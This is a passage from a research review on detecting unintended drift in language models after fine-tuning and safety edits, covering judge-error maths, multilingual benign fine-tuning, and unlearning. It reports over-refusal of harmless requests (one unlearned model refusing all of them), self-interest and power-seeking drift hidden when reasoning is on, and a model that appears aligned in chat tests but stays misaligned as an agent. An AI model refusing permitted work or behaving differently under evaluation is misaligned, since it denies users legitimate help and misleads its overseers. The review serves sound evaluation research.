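| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

The test detected no self-interest drift up to a dose of 75% with reasoning on, but the same weights had drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. A developer who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have passed a model that changes sharply when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

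A little reasoning hides most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced it from 21 points to 5, although the model had usually not finished reasoning by then. Part of the effect may not depend on the content of the reasoning. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, the drift fell from 23 points to 15, but this result is less certain. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2% of replies, so the model did not seem to be planning misaligned answers and then covering them up.

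How a test handles unfinished answers also affects how much drift it detects. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any reply that ran out of tokens and asked the question again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the test could detect a drift of about 4 points at the 75% dose. Discarding the unfinished replies had probably hidden some of the drift.

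Averaging over dispositions can also hide drift. In a preliminary test of seven dispositions, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points after fully harmful training, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions for the main study, and the score on these fell by 12 points. The largest of several noisy results tends to shrink when retested, so testing again on new questions was a sensible precaution.

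Readings of Qwen's internal activity agreed with the answers it gave without reasoning. At the 75% dose, the reading for power-seeking and the drift in those answers had both reached 71% of their full shift. But training on correct advice had already moved that reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's self-interest answers less aligned. Internal readings therefore show that a model has changed, but judging whether the change is harmful requires a harmless fine-tune for comparison.

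### When a judge's errors cancel

The classifier makes mistakes, and so does any other model used as a judge. Kaplan argues that this matters little for drift, because errors that are the same before and after an edit cancel in the comparison. Suppose a share a of the replies is truly aligned, and the judge marks as aligned a share s of the aligned replies and, wrongly, a share w of the misaligned ones. The recorded rate is then

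r = s a + w (1 − a)

If the edit changes a to a′ and the judge's error rates stay the same, the recorded drift is

r′ − r = (s − w)(a′ − a)

If there is no true change, the recorded drift is zero, as Kaplan says. But a real change appears smaller than it is. The classifier for medical advice labelled every known correct answer safe and 77% of known harmful answers harmful, so s − w is 0.77. At the full dose, it labelled 54% of the model's answers harmful. If it makes errors at the same rates on the models' own answers, the true share is about 70%.

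The cancellation fails if the edit changes the judge's error rates to s′ and w′. The recorded drift then has an extra part,

a′(s′ − s) + (1 − a′)(w′ − w)

Suppose 90% of replies are aligned both before and after an edit, but the edited model writes more bluntly, and the judge now recognises 93% of aligned replies instead of 98%. The judge would record a drift of 0.9 × (−0.05), or −4.5 points, although alignment hadn't changed. This drift exceeds the 3.2-point detection limit in size. The null test, which Kaplan cites as evidence that errors cancel, shows only that constant errors cancel, because it compares a model with itself and the style of the answers can't change.

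Safety edits often change a model's style, for example by making it more apologetic, and judges respond to style. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for twelve biases, including preferences for longer or more assertive answers, and found that even strong judges are highly susceptible to several. Judges can also miss a loss of ability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too.

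Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's errors can be far from cancelling out when two models' scores are compared. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with error bars that excluded zero. Both judges were much better at telling right from wrong answers for Qwen (s − w of 0.38 and 0.53) than for Gemma (0.09 and 0.18). Correcting the scores with one set of error rates for both models made the error worse, with one judge's estimate of the difference at −33.0 points. An edited model should resemble its original much more closely than these two models resemble each other, but the same remedy applies. People label a sample of answers from each version, and the researcher estimates the judge's error rates separately for each.

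### A harmless fine-tune in several languages

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, using three seeds. They then used an automatic safety classifier, called a guard, to check the model's answers to 291 harmful requests in each language. The share of Korean answers flagged by the guard rose from 5.2% to 17.9% after fine-tuning, while the English share hardly changed. The Korean rise was just as large when the training data contained no Korean.

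Native Korean speakers then read some of the answers without knowing which version had produced them. Three readers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, while the guard measured a rise of 14.1 points for the same training run. An author who also read some of the answers found more unsafe ones after the fine-tune, but the increase could have been due to chance. The drift was therefore probably real, but smaller than the guard measured.

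The guard's error rate differed between the two models. In a random sample of answers that the author had marked safe, it flagged 1 of 97 from the original model and 6 of 89 from the fine-tuned model. It also flagged the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless requests 5.5 percentage points more often than the original's. If that increase came entirely from a change in style, subtracting it would leave only about 7 of the 12.7 points. This correction is rough, since the harmless requests were written to look unsafe and the fine-tuned model may have given some bad answers to them. But scoring harmless requests with the same guard takes little work, and it tests for changes in the guard's errors that a null test cannot detect.

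The guard also seems to have missed answers in Swahili that it should have flagged. When it judged the Swahili text directly, it recorded a rise of only 0.3 points. Nikkumbh and colleagues took the answers it had passed, translated them into English, and had it judge them again. This brought the total share flagged to 17.9% for the original model and 25% to 29% for the fine-tuned ones. Nobody checked the translations, so the size of this rise is uncertain, but a comparison based only on the guard's judgments of the Swahili text would have missed it.

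Nikkumbh and colleagues also tested whether any change to the weights of the same size would have had this effect. They made two random updates, each as large as the real one in every part of the network. These changed the Korean rate by +0.3 and −0.3 points, against +14.1 for the real update, so size alone does not explain the drift. The random updates also left the model's general ability unchanged, which makes them a weak control for the side effects of training. A random change to millions of weights probably has little effect on anything in particular, whereas training changes the weights in directions that affect the output. A harmless fine-tune is the better control for a safety edit, and a random update is a useful addition.

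Scaling the real update down to a quarter of its strength was more informative. The Korean rate rose by 4.0 points with no detectable loss of general ability, but subtracting the guard's change on harmless requests left a rise of 3.2 points, which was within the noise.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, show that the direction of drift also depends on the model and the language. They translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version. When they trained Gemma-3-4B in Portuguese, it complied with about four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance hardly changed when they trained and tested it in English. After training in Hindi, Qwen3-0.6B's compliance with harmful requests in English fell from 83.2% to 36.5%, though this may be a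 sign of general damage. Changes in general ability did not reliably predict changes in safety.

Hawkins and colleagues translated all non-English answers into English before an automatic judge scored them. This avoids relying on the judge's knowledge of other languages but makes the result depend on the translation. They expect translation errors to matter little because refusals are easy to recognise. The Korean readings suggest this expectation is worth checking with people.

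### The same test for safety edits

All the drift described so far came from ordinary or harmful fine-tuning. The best-documented unintended change from safety edits is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Testing for it requires harmless requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out that a test made up only of harmful requests cannot distinguish a model that refuses selectively from one that refuses everything.

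*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest to Kaplan's design. It trained a model with 8 billion parameters to resist adversarial prompts and compared it with a control given the same amount of training. Refusals of harmless requests phrased like attacks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, compared with a rise of 8 to 10 points in the control. Refusals of plain harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 32–36%, compared with a rise of 0.2 points in the control. Training in general therefore explains little of the increase.

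The size of the effect depends on what else is in the training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that over-refusal remained strong when general harmless instructions were added, but was much lower when the added harmless requests shared wording with the harmful ones. In the Korean study, mixing copies of the original model's refusals into the training data reduced the flagged answers to about 6%, but raised refusals of harmless English requests from 9.6% in the original model to about 15%. Nikkumbh and colleagues warn that the guard may favour explicit refusal phrases, which this training teaches. No person read these answers, so part of the apparent safety gain could be a change of style.

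For unlearning, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, show that standard scores can miss severe over-refusal. They made models forget hazardous knowledge by pushing the network's internal activity on that material in a chosen direction. One version used a random direction, and another used a direction associated with refusal. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Model | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General questions answered correctly | Harmless instructions refused |
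|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Random direction | 34.0% | 62.7% | 4.8% |
| Refusal direction | 31.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

The edits score nearly the same on the two usual measures, yet one of them made the model refuse every harmless instruction in the test. Dang and colleagues chose that edit's direction to produce this effect, so the result does not show how often it happens by accident. Edits using the random direction sometimes caused harm too. After one such edit, Mistral-7B correctly classified 6.1% of positive film reviews, down from 89.8%, because nearly all its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". Dang and colleagues give no null test or detection limits, so the small changes in their tables are hard to interpret.

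*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) used unlearning to remove a model's refusals on one topic, the opposite of a safety edit. Its results show that the effects of unlearning can spread well beyond the target. When Mistral's refusals in a general "safety" category were removed, its refusal rate on a test of bias fell from 96.5% to 39.5%. Adding examples from the other topics to the training data raised that rate only to 56.5%.

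No study seems to apply Kaplan's whole design to an unlearned or safety-trained model. Large rises in over-refusal are well documented, but small drifts in other dispositions, such as self-interest or acceptance of oversight, are not. It is also unknown whether reasoning would hide drift from a safety edit as it hid drift from bad medical advice. The effects of safety training are also harder to test because its examples often resemble the test questions. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests but left it misaligned when it acted as an agent. The test should therefore include tasks unlike the training examples.

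Over-refusal would be a practical place to start, but testing for it takes more requests than many studies use. Suppose the original model refuses 5% of harmless requests and the edited one 8%. By the same calculation as before, detecting this rise 80% of the time takes about 1,050 independent requests per model. With the 250 harmless requests that Nikkumbh and colleagues used in English, the smallest rise detectable at that rate would be between 6 and 7 percentage points. Pairing the two models' answers to each request should lower this threshold somewhat, but a study of that size could still miss a rise of several points.
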